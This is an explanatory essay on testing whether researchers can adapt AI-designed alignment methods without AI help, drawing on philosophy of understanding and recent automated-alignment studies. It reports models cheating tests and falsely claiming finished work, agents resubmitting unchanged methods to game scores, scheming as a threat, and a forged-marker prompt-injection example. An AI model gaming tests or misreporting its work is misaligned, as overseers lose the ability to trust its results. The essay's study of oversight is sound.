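# Adapting AI-designed alignment methods without AI help as a test of human understanding

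## What the test asks of researchers and why it is wanted

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. A model may abandon a correct answer because the user believes something else, which researchers call sycophancy. It may also follow an instruction that an outsider has planted in a web page the model was only supposed to read. An alignment method is a procedure, such as a way of training or editing a model, meant to stop such behaviour.

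An alignment method that works in one setting may fail in another. Some methods depend on the model's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged and how information passes between them. A method that alters the signals at one kind of layer has nothing to act on in a model without that kind of layer. Other methods depend on a threat model, which is a description of what may go wrong, who or what would cause it, and what that person or system knows and can do. Training that protects a model against outsiders using crude tricks may do little against an attacker who has read a description of the training.

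AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a code editor, now also design alignment methods. Anthropic published a study of such work on ten alignment failures in August 2026. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and revises the methods based on the results. A method is AI-designed if its central idea and working details came from an AI system, even if people set the problem. People still have to decide whether to rely on the method, and that decision depends partly on whether any of them understand it.

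### The test from start to finish

The modification test is one way to check whether people understand an AI-designed alignment method. Researchers who know the field study the method, called the source method, along with any code, data and explanation the organisers provide. They then receive a target case, which is a new setting, architecture or threat model where the source method does not work without changes. Without help from any AI system (the unaided condition), they adapt the method so that it works there. The organisers run the adapted method and score the result.

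Suppose an AI agent has found a way to train a chat model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages. Its recipe puts a special label on all outside text, mixes two kinds of training example in a fixed ratio and stops training early. A researcher must then adapt the recipe to an assistant that reads emails from other people, where an attacker can forge the label. Anyone can repeat the recipe, but adapting it requires knowing what each part is for, and in particular whether the label itself makes the model ignore the hidden instructions or merely accompanies whatever does. Some philosophers of science defend the idea that this kind of ability amounts to understanding.

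A failure is hard to interpret, because perhaps nobody could have made the source method work in the target case.

### Why a good benchmark score may not be enough

A developer may need more than a benchmark to judge an alignment method. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. If the model misbehaves less often on the benchmark after the treatment, the method has worked on those cases, but it is unclear how much this shows about the behaviour the developer cares about.

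*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the fullest account of why a safety assessment produced with AI help may tell us less than people suppose. They imagine a programme in which people and one generation of AI agents research how to align the next. The programme ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage by the agents and argue that the assessment could still look convincing and be catastrophically wrong.

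The test is wanted because of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. Nobody can safely put a very capable system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers measure stand-ins: they test the model's honesty with set questions, look for warning signs in its internal activity, or try techniques on weaker and safer models. Somebody then has to judge, without a benchmark to settle the question, how far those results apply to the real situation.

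People also face this problem in their own alignment research, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the errors may be harder to find when agents do the work.

- **Optimisation pressure.** Developers train agents on human approval, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss.
- **Alien mistakes.** An agent may slip in ways no colleague would. It might name a file `scheming_test.py`, for instance, and so give the test away to the model under test.
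- **Correlated research.** Agents that share weights and training data tend to be wrong together. Ten papers that all support the same reassuring conclusion are worth much less if all ten lean on one untested theory of how models behave.
- **Volume.** Agents can produce far more research than people, and hidden dependencies are harder to trace through a larger pile.
- **Arguments beyond human reach.** A method for aligning systems much more capable than people may rest on concepts that no person can follow.

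In most sciences, repeated attempts eventually correct bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because an overly optimistic assessment can lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the mistake.

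AI models do sometimes cheat and misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues report from the developers' own documents that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. But people caught those cases. Bowkis and colleagues argue that other errors will go unnoticed, but they do not compare how often reviewers miss flaws in human and in AI-made alignment research. Of their five arguments, the one about optimisation pressure seems the most solid, because it needs only the premise that training rewards what reviewers like. The one about arguments that humans cannot follow concerns AI systems that may or may not come to use such arguments.

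The modification test would help with only some of these problems. Training may have taught an agent to write reports that satisfy reviewers of the original experiment, but someone who has to adapt the method to a new case could still find weak points those reviewers missed. Testing people on one method at a time does little about correlated errors across hundreds of papers. If the argument behind a method is beyond human understanding, the participants will presumably fail, and the developer will at least have learned of the problem.

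A developer who does not understand a method might still have grounds to trust whatever produced it. According to *Automation collapse*, people who check AI-written safety algorithms by experiment can gain confidence in them in two ways: by understanding afterwards what the AI did and why the result is safe, or by having good reason to trust the whole system that produced it. Carlsmith's April 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. A reader can evaluate the output of a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or the process behind it by asking about its peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two. For example, an employer's code review may catch every innocent bug but miss the ones an employee hid on purpose, so it is adequate only if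 the employer also has some reason to think the employee honest.

That second kind of evidence is easy to get with human colleagues, because researchers usually know whether a colleague is trying to do good work. It is harder to get with AI systems, and Carlsmith points out that people then have to rely more on their ability to judge the output. The modification test measures something close to that ability in the people who would have to use it.

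Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful about empirical alignment research, which is a large part of the field. He thinks it resembles ordinary science, in which researchers form a hypothesis and test it by experiment. They have unusually good access to their subject, since they can inspect a model's internals as well as its behaviour, and their experiments run at computer speed. He sees no reason why this work should be much harder to evaluate than biology or neuroscience. He worries more about conceptual research, which he defines as research that nobody can check by experiment or formal proof when they need to judge it. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and he considers their record in comparable fields, such as philosophy and futurism, to be weak.

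The two positions overlap on the last step, in which someone combines scattered evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Carlsmith counts this step as partly conceptual, and it is the one that Bowkis and colleagues fear most. They differ over the experiments themselves. Bowkis and colleagues hold that even tasks that look crisp contain many small judgement calls. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous response, and those choices affect what the experiment means. If they are right, a researcher can rerun an experiment, get the same numbers and still not know how strong the evidence is. Most candidates for the modification test will probably be empirical methods, with code to run and results to compare. The test is therefore best suited to the empirical work that Carlsmith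 is already optimistic about, and is less useful for the work he is not optimistic about.

### Why asking people is weak evidence

The cheapest way to learn whether researchers understand a method is to ask them. Psychologists have reasons to distrust the answer.

The best-known experiments are Rozenblit and Keil's on the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one can explain something in more depth than one can. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes the procedure. Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including can openers and zips, and then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Then they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation,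 and rated themselves again. Across several variations of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

The overestimate was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts (national capitals), stories (the plots of films) or procedures (how to cook pasta). This should concern anyone judging an alignment method, because understanding one involves both procedure (which scripts to run and in what order) and causes (why the training changes the model as it does). A researcher might judge her command of the scripts quite accurately but badly overrate her grasp of the causes. Ordinary language makes the two easy to confuse. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how it uses short-range radio waves.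 Similarly, a researcher who says she understands how a method works may mean only that she can get it to run.

Having people explain something before they rate their understanding of it does not fully fix this. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If struggling to explain one thing lowers people's confidence about another, then the lower rating at least partly reflects a general loss of confidence, and is a poor measure of what they know about the thing they rated.

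Other psychologists have found the effect in experts as well as novices, though a researcher who has spent two weeks with a method is better placed than a volunteer who gets a surprise question about a zip. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin et al., 2026) suggests as a cause that people may believe they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. This applies with some force to researchers who use AI all day. Such a researcher could report in good faith that she understands a method when she understands it only with AI at hand. The test rules out AI help largely to detect such cases.

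Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, extend the worry from individuals to whole fields. They define illusions of understanding as errors that arise from false beliefs about one's own understanding, and they add two kinds to the illusion of explanatory depth. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those their AI tools can test. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe the tools have no standpoint or represent every standpoint. Experiments that Messeri and Crockett review found that people trust AI more for tasks that seem objective and require deliberation, and that trust rises further when the workload is heavy or the task is hard. These conditions are common in research. Messeri and Crockett see a risk that scientists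 who rely on such tools will produce more and understand less. They wrote before AI agents were designing alignment methods, and they argue from studies of trust and cognition without measuring what any group of scientists understood. But they also argue that more capable AI will not solve the problem, because it comes from people's mistaken beliefs about their own understanding.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies to Shiffrin and colleagues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and he questions whether incompleteness should be called an illusion. He recommends that scientists treat every explanation as provisional and use tools such as preregistration, in which they commit to their predictions before they see the data. Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t forget the world outside the lab*, trace the problem to researchers who overestimate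 how far their results hold beyond curated laboratory conditions, and they propose work on applied, less tidy problems to expose this. The modification test can use both remedies, since it takes a method out of the conditions in which it first succeeded and can require participants to state in advance what their changes will do.

### Verified findings and understood ones

Heidari and Mohseni's *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026) comes closer than any of these to calling for the test. They assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate and efficient than people at the core tasks of science, and ask what would be left for people to do. They answer that one indispensable aim of science is human understanding that a community holds collectively and passes on.

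Heidari and Mohseni therefore sort findings into two kinds. A finding is verified when someone has checked it by methods the community accepts, such as independent replication or a computer check of a formal proof. It is understood when, in addition, members of the community can explain, defend and contest it. Their example is from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results, many with proofs in a form that software can check. A mathematician who checks such a proof line by line may learn that the theorem holds without learning why. For results like these, Heidari and Mohseni say the community must be able to explain and criticise the key ideas, reproduce the argument without the machine, and extend its methods to new problems. The modification test applies roughly the same standard to alignment methods.

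An AI-designed alignment method with a good benchmark score is at best a verified finding. The score shows only that a proxy for good behaviour improved, which is weaker verification than proof-checking software's confirmation that a theorem's formal statement follows from its premises. Heidari and Mohseni would let people use findings that nobody yet understands, much as doctors prescribe lithium, provided that papers label them honestly. They would also have researchers prioritise understanding the findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse. A method that keeps a widely used AI system in check would be a high priority.

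Scientists have always relied on work they do not understand themselves, from statistical software to results from other departments, and some philosophers object that relying on AI is no different as long as the AI has proved reliable. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a scientist depends on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the work, and others can question that person and hold them to account. No such person exists when everyone depends on an AI system whose output no human understands.

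The reply is a good one, but it only requires a few specialists to be able to adapt an alignment method, provided that the other engineers who use it can consult them. It also assumes that human understanding is worth having for its own sake, and a developer who only wants a safe product could reject that assumption and settle for reliability. For that developer, Heidari and Mohseni have a second argument, which is that past accuracy does not guarantee accuracy in new domains, and people need a way to confirm it that does not depend entirely on the systems they are checking. This argument is especially strong in alignment, where the question is whether AI systems are reliable and pursue the goals people gave them. A track record that AI systems helped compile cannot settle that question alone.

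### Whether anyone has proposed or run it

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the complete test. An explicit proposal could exist in a forum post or a laboratory's internal documents, but the closest published work seems to be Heidari and Mohseni's paper, which covers science in general and reports no experiment. They make recommendations for every phase of research, from choosing a question to peer review. The recommendations closest to a test are that doctoral programmes examine students through oral defences of their methods, live analyses and critiques of unfamiliar work. They think it is pointless to police whether students used AI along the way, since no one can verify it, and care instead whether people can answer for the work without AI. The examinations they recommend don't include adapting a method that an AI system designed.

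Alignment researchers have proposed similar experiments in which people keep their AI help, because the aim is to see how well people and AI systems do together. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that non-experts use AI agents to work on research problems whose solutions appeared too late for the agents to have learned them. Carlsmith describes a version in which physicists from outside string theory use capable AI systems to reproduce recent string theory results that the systems have never seen. In the modification test, people work without AI help. The available evidence on that condition concerns parts of the test: transfer experiments in education, experiments in which programmers maintain software, and cases in which people extended results that AI systems had produced.

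## Deciding what kind of understanding the test should detect

A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not know what to do when it breaks down. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, use this example to argue that what people need to understand about a technology depends on what they want to do with it. The same seems true of alignment methods. One researcher may be able to run a method, another to explain why it works, a third to predict when it will fail, and a fourth to build a new version for a different case. The modification test requires the last of these abilities. How much success at it shows about the others depends on how understanding relates to ability, which philosophers of science have debated for about twenty years.

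Before that, most of them neglected understanding. De Regt (2019), in *From Explanation to Understanding*, traces the neglect to Carl Hempel, who dominated the philosophy of explanation in the 1950s and 1960s. Hempel thought that words like "comprehensible" describe the psychology of whoever gives or receives an explanation, and so have no place in the logical analysis of explanations. A tester who agreed with him would check whether the explanation of a method is correct, not whether anyone understands it. Philosophers who tie understanding to ability give the tester something more to check, since outsiders can observe what a person can do.

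### What each account predicts a researcher could do

We can compare the accounts using the invented recipe from earlier, which trains a chat model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages. Suppose the recipe labels outside text by putting one marker before it and another after it. Some training pages contain a planted instruction, which the right answer ignores. Others contain harmless instructions that the user asked about, such as how to bake a cake, and the right answer uses them. The target case is an email assistant, where an attacker can type the closing marker in an email so that the rest of the email looks as if the user wrote it.

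The most developed account began with *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2005), which proposed a general criterion for when a theory is intelligible to scientists. Under this criterion, intelligibility depends on context, so a theory can become intelligible or stop being so over time. De Regt developed this further in his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. A theory is intelligible to them if it has qualities that help them use it. Because physicists differ in their skills, a theory that is easy to picture may suit one group, while an abstract one suits another.

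De Regt also gives a test for intelligibility. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without exact calculations. He thinks intelligibility matters because scientists have to decide how to apply a theory. For example, the kinetic theory treats a gas as a crowd of particles that obey Newton's laws. To get from there to Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, someone has to build a model of the gas and decide what to simplify. Physicists did this with the ideal gas model, and later built others to explain more, including one that treats two-atom molecules as dumbbells. De Regt argues that people can make such decisions well only if the theory is intelligible to them.

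A researcher who understood the web-page recipe in this way could tell, without running anything, roughly what would happen if the training left out the harmless pages. The model would probably start to ignore all outside text, including the cake recipe the user wanted. Adapting the recipe for email looks a lot like building a new gas model, since she has to decide which parts to keep and no rule settles it. But she might also adapt it successfully by running the training forty times with different settings and no expectation about any of them. A tester who wants to detect de Regt's ability should therefore have her write down what she expects each change to do before she tries it.

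De Regt presents his criterion as sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher with poor intuitions who works everything out on paper may also understand the recipe. *Technological Understanding* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) reports a criticism by Boon, who would define intelligibility more broadly, as the ability to use a theory in reasoning to solve relevant problems. On her definition, adapting a method is closer to this ability than predicting the method's effects is.

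De Regt writes about theories, whereas an alignment method is a procedure. De Jong and De Haro extend his criterion to designed objects. They count an object as intelligible to someone who can recognise, without operating it, what it will characteristically do. They have in mind physical devices such as MRI scanners, and say that software would need further theoretical work. A bigger difficulty is that many alignment methods come with only a loose idea of why they work. De Regt allows that psychologists and sociologists get by with loosely defined principles. A reviewer of his book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* asks how he can allow this and still exclude intelligent design for having no principles that yield specific explanations. The organisers of a test face a similar problem if a participant explains the recipe by saying that it "makes the model more careful", and they should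 require her to derive something specific from that claim.

In *Understanding as representation manipulability*, Wilkenfeld (2013) argues that to understand something is to have a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. He reasons that understanding a thing has something to do with being able to manipulate it, and that because understanding is mental, the manipulation must be mental too. On his account, which representations count depends on their practical effects.

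On this account, a researcher who understands the recipe can imagine removing the label, work out what the model would then be trained on, and guess what it would learn. Someone who has memorised the recipe as a list of steps can also imagine removing the label, but doing so doesn't change what he expects from the rest of the process.

A working adaptation is the sort of practical effect Wilkenfeld asks for, but it cannot show whether the researcher manipulated a mental representation of the method or only the method itself. Someone can edit the code and watch the results with very little mental representation of how the method works. Organisers who follow Wilkenfeld would therefore ask for a written design before giving anyone access to a computer.

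**Hills.** Alison Hills, in her 2016 paper *Understanding Why*, gives the most specific list of abilities. She is concerned with understanding why something is so. In the example, the fact might be that the trained model ignores planted instructions, and the reason might be that it has learned to treat anything between the markers as reading matter. Someone who understands why, Hills holds, can in the right circumstances do six things:

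- follow another person's explanation of the fact;
- explain it in her own words;
- work out the fact from the reason;
- give the reason when she hears the fact;
- work out what follows from a similar reason in a similar case;
- give the right reason for a similar fact in a similar case.

A researcher who adapts the recipe for email has probably drawn a conclusion about a similar case. For example, if the model ignores text because it is between the markers, it will follow instructions placed after a forged closing marker. So the test mainly measures the two abilities that concern similar cases. Experiments on transfer in education suggest that the degree of similarity makes a large difference.

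Hills's list covers only reasoning and explaining, though, so a researcher could have all six abilities and still fail the test because she cannot get the training code to run. She could also adapt the method well but explain the adaptation badly. A tester would learn more about her explanations from half an hour of questions than from the adaptation.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) is a theory of causal explanation, and is only indirectly about the people who understand the explanations. According to Woodward, a causal explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The differences that matter are interventions, which change a factor so that any effect on the outcome has to come through that factor. For instance, a falling barometer precedes a storm, but nobody can cause a storm by pushing the needle down. The label in the recipe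 may likewise accompany the outcome without causing it.

De Jong and De Haro report that Kuorikoski and Ylikoski later used such what-if questions to measure a person's understanding. The more of them someone can answer, and the more accurately, the better she understands. A researcher who understood the recipe could predict what would happen if she trained with the pages but without the label, or with the label but without the planted instructions. The organisers could check each prediction by making the change and running the training.

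Adapting a method amounts to answering one what-if question, about the target case, with a working method. This is unusually demanding, but it covers only a small part of the range of such questions. Asking ten what-if questions would cover more of the range but would require ten training runs.

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose a test that consists only of questions. Some ask for information, some ask the respondent to arrange information into an explanation, and some ask how things would be different in other circumstances. For the recipe, a tester might ask in what ratio it mixes the two kinds of page, why it includes harmless pages, and what would happen with half as many. Anyone with the write-up at hand can answer the first question, and an articulate AI agent may have answered the second there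 too. Only the what-if question makes participants go beyond what they have read, and it is the type closest to the modification test.

Later work has developed the proposal but does not seem to have produced scores for researchers. De Jong and De Haro apply it to technology. They match each kind of engagement with a technology to its own set of what-if questions, about changes in an object's structure, performance or appropriateness, but they do not attempt a numerical measure. According to the notes for the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), de Regt and his colleagues have begun to work on a benchmark for degrees of understanding.

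### Objections from knowledge, know-how and control

Kareem Khalifa thinks philosophers have made too much of these abilities. He argues that anything worth saying about scientific understanding can be put in terms of knowing explanations. People understand why something happens when they know a correct explanation of it. They understand it better when they know more of the explanation, or know it in a more scientific way, which includes having compared it with its plausible rivals. Khalifa regards the ability to draw conclusions from an explanation as ordinary reasoning that needs no special theory.

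Even someone who agrees with Khalifa has a reason to use the adaptation test, because it gives indirect evidence that participants know something true about the method and can reason from it. On Khalifa's view, a tester could apparently examine participants on the explanation instead. That would work for the kinetic theory of gases, because the examiners know the answers, but for an AI-designed alignment method there may be no answer key. The agent that proposed the method will usually have offered an explanation, but it may be wrong, and participants can memorise it. The organisers can score an adaptation by running it, even if they don't know why the method works.

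In *EMU and inference*, Newman objects that Khalifa's explanatory model of understanding ignores part of what inference involves. He also criticises rival accounts in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (2012), because they show how to recognise that someone understands but not what understanding consists of. That may be a serious gap in a philosophical theory, but it matters much less to a tester, who only needs to recognise understanding.

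Emily Sullivan's objection has more practical consequences. She accepts that understanding involves abilities such as constructing explanations and drawing conclusions, but denies that this makes it a kind of know-how, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. She thinks ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same sort of cognitive abilities. One reply is that people use an ability to learn a fact, but have to gain one to understand something. Suppose a reliable colleague tells a researcher that the recipe needs harmless pages. The researcher learns this fact by using her ability to judge whom to believe, but she doesn't gain the ability to work out what would happen without those pages.

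Whoever wins that argument, Sullivan is surely right that practical skill is different from understanding, and adapting a method takes a lot of practical skill. Participants must find out why a training run crashed, choose settings and notice when a data file is corrupt. A theorist who understands exactly why the forged marker is dangerous could do worse than an engineer who is just quick with training code. Organisers can reduce the problem by supplying code that already runs in the target case, or an engineer who carries out instructions without offering ideas. They are unlikely to eliminate it, because some of the decisions that reveal understanding are also engineering decisions.

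Johannes Lenhard's work on simulation raises the strongest objection to the test. In *Surprised by a Nanowire* (2006), he discusses physicists who simulated, atom by atom, a nickel tip touching a gold surface. When the simulated tip pulled away, the gold stretched into a very thin wire. The result surprised the physicists, and experiments later confirmed it. They had written down the laws that governed the simulated atoms, but nobody could follow how so many calculations produced the wire. Researchers can still get a feel for how such a model behaves, and learn to control the phenomenon, by varying the simulation and watching the pictures. Lenhard calls this a pragmatic kind of understanding and accepts that the model stays opaque.

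A participant with plenty of computing time could treat the recipe the same way, varying the ratio, moving the markers, training for longer, and keeping whatever helps. She might well pass the test without being able to say why her version works. This approach is realistic, because trying many settings and keeping the best is routine in machine learning.

Control learned by trial and error is most trustworthy near the cases people have tried, which limits its value even if control is all the developer wanted. The alignment problems that worry Bowkis and colleagues involve very capable systems that nobody can safely experiment on. A feel for how weaker models behave may not carry over to these systems. A theory of why the method works may not carry over either, but people can at least list its assumptions and check them one at a time. Scientists also seem to want more than reliable output.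 According to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), they would not be satisfied even with an oracle whose predictions always came true.

The other answer is to limit trial and error. A participant who may run the training only three times has to choose her changes for a reason, so the test would measure something closer to what de Regt and Wilkenfeld describe. But competent researchers experiment too, and under a strict limit some who understand the method will run out of attempts.

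### Adapting a method with a false theory

A researcher may also adapt a method successfully because she has a useful but false theory of it. Some ability theorists accept that this can count as understanding. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, holds that the crucial condition for understanding is an intelligible theory, which need not be true. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, likewise argues that people can understand a subject through an inaccurate representation, provided they can manipulate it to serve the interests that matter in the context.

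De Regt's historical case is phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed escaped from things as they burned. No such substance exists, but chemists used the idea to explain burning, breathing and the properties of metals, and to discover new gases. Henry Cavendish isolated hydrogen in 1766, and Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774 and called it "dephlogisticated air". Metals gain weight when strong heating turns them to powder, although the theory held that they lost phlogiston. Chemists knew this, but for a long time they did not think it refuted the theory.

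A team that passes the modification test could be in the same position as the phlogiston chemists. Suppose its members think the trained model treats everything between the markers as unreliable, but it has learned only to ignore commands there. Under either theory, the repair for the email assistant is to make the closing marker impossible to forge. The team does this, the assistant ignores planted commands, and the team passes. Then an attacker sends an email that contains no commands but falsely states that a supplier has changed its bank details. The team expects the model to treat this statement as unreliable, but the model treats it as true.

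By de Regt's account, the team did understand the recipe to some degree, and perhaps that is the right way to use the word. A developer would still want to know about the bank details. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article raises a related objection: just-so stories could meet de Regt's conditions, because an explanation made up to suit the known facts can be intelligible, consistent and in line with the evidence. With alignment methods, it is easy to make up a reason why some training change made a model behave better. An adaptation tests such a story only if a rival story would have led to a different adaptation. Organisers should therefore write down at least two plausible explanations of the source method and look for a target case where these would lead to different adaptations.

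### Four things a tester may want to know

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries that AI systems will produce theories that predict accurately but leave scientists unable to "argue about them, extend them, or know when they break". A person can have one of these abilities without the others, so for alignment methods it helps to separate them, and to add the more modest ability to run the method.

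| What the researcher can do | A direct way to check | What a successful adaptation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Run the method | Have her reproduce the original result | Makes it likely, though she may have replaced the parts she could not run |
| Say why it works | Ask what each part does and what would happen without it, then try it | Indirect evidence, which is weaker the more she relied on trial and error |
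| Say when it will fail | Show her several settings and ask which will defeat the method | Very little, because the organisers have already told her that it fails in the target case |
| Build a new version | Give her a case in which the method does not work | Direct evidence |

People can have a more advanced ability without having the simpler ones. De Jong and De Haro mention a shipyard owner who knows a great deal about what her vessels can do but could not sail one. They distinguish operation, where the aim and the device are both given, from design, where the aim is given and someone has to come up with the device, and from innovation, where people choose both. The modification test is mostly a test of design, since the organisers set the aim and the participants produce the method. A participant who does well has shown some ability to design, but may still be slower than a technician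 at running the original method.

The row about failure should probably concern a developer most, because the test organisers point out the problem and nobody does so in real use. If a company connects its chat model to email, for example, someone has to notice that an attacker can now type the closing marker, even though the benchmark scores still look fine. A researcher who is good at repairing methods but bad at noticing when they fail would pass the modification test and might be little help in practice.

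Organisers can test whether participants know when the source method fails by adding a short exercise before they reveal the target case. They might describe eight settings, four of which defeat the method, and ask participants to pick out those four and give reasons. There are 70 ways to choose four settings from eight, so a participant who guesses has about a 1.4% chance of getting all four right. The organisers need to run the method in all eight settings beforehand to confirm where it fails. They should also include one or two settings that look likely to defeat the method but don't, because a participant who expects failure everywhere has not understood much.

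Knowing why the method works is harder to define, and the test gives only indirect evidence of it. The evidence is stronger if the participant predicted the effect of her changes, needed few attempts, and can explain which parts of the original method she kept and why. If she did none of these, her success shows little more than that she can build a new version.

A single success may also be luck. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that practical understanding requires skills, not just abilities. Skills in his sense are specific to particular tasks, learnable, and partly under the person's control, and the person must be responsible for having them. A participant who happens to try the right marker on her first attempt has shown less than one who adapts the recipe to email and then to a calendar assistant, so a second target case is more useful than it may seem.

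### Whether one person has to understand it

So far the participant has been a single researcher, but teams do most alignment research. One member of a team may know how the training code handles the markers, another how attackers write their emails, and a third how the mix of pages affects the model. Together they might adapt the recipe even though none of them could do it alone, which leaves open whether anyone on the team understands the method.

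The accounts differ on whether understanding belongs to individuals or groups. Wilkenfeld ties understanding to a representation in the mind, and the abilities Hills describes belong most naturally to one person who can both explain the fact and apply the reason elsewhere. On either view, the three researchers understand parts of the recipe. De Regt's criterion is easier to apply to a group, because it refers to "scientists" in a context and he allows standards of intelligibility to vary between scientific communities. Heidari and Mohseni go further and say that no single individual holds scientific understanding.

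A developer has to decide whether to test individuals or a team. If the company would send a team to repair the method in an emergency, it makes sense to test a team and let its members rely on one another. However, a team could pass because one member understands the whole method and the others only help with routine work, or because the members each understand part of it and ask one another the right questions. The company has a problem in the first case as soon as that one member resigns, and may have a problem in the second case when anyone does. Peter Naur made a similar point in 1985 when he argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up.

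To tell these situations apart, the organisers can put the what-if questions to each member separately before the team meets. Some questions should cut across specialities, such as how a forged marker would affect a model that had seen fewer harmless pages. The organisers can also repeat the exercise on a second target case with one member absent. If the team succeeds whoever is missing, several people probably understand the method as a whole. If it succeeds only when the training specialist is there, the developer can ask that specialist for a better write-up.

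AI systems complicate the question because a researcher and her AI system may also form a capable team. Barman and colleagues intend their framework to measure understanding in humans, machine learning models, and humans assisted by a model. A developer could reasonably want to know about any of the three, but the modification test measures only what humans understand without assistance, and results for the other two cannot replace that measurement. If a researcher adapts the recipe with an AI agent's help, the pair may well understand the method, but her success doesn't show whether she understands it herself.

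## Choosing the AI-designed method and what participants are given

The web-page recipe was made up, but organisers of a real test have many AI-designed alignment methods to choose from. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the study Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, and the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Organisers have to pick one and decide what participants may read about it and for how long. A bad choice can spoil the test. If any specialist could have invented the method, participants may succeed using what they already knew, and if the reading material contains the answer, they only have to find it.

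### How the agents found 1,601 methods

The ten failures include sycophancy, deception, social bias and prompt injection, in which a model obeys hidden instructions like those in the web-page example. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a small, openly available language model with plenty of room to improve. They gave five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, up to 48 hours to improve it. Four other agents had first written a shared survey of published methods.

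In each cycle, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, ranked a few ideas, wrote up the best one and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and a separate program scored the result. Every cycle began in a fresh session, so the agent knew what it had already tried only from a file of notes. Agents could not train on benchmark questions, write the training answers themselves or take them from a larger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

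The agents tried to raise a score over three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed:

share closed = (result after training − result before) / (1 − result before)

A method that raises the model's score from 0.50 to 0.80 closes 60% of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together before taking the root, so a method that brings no improvement on just one benchmark scores zero overall. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a proxy for what the user wants.

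Chen and colleagues then checked whether the gains extended beyond those benchmarks. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten failures. They also tested one leading method for each failure on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in conversations run by Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The improvement mostly held in both tests. In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

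The number of benchmarks used to develop a method matters when choosing a source method. When Chen and colleagues had a team raise its score on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark, and it made the model worse on another. There may be nothing to understand about such a method except the quirks of one benchmark.

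Even the winning methods have drawbacks, and some may have scored well partly by luck. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and the study's check on general ability could not detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Another monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and one such re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard. Organisers should therefore retrain a source method several times to confirm that it works before they adopt it.

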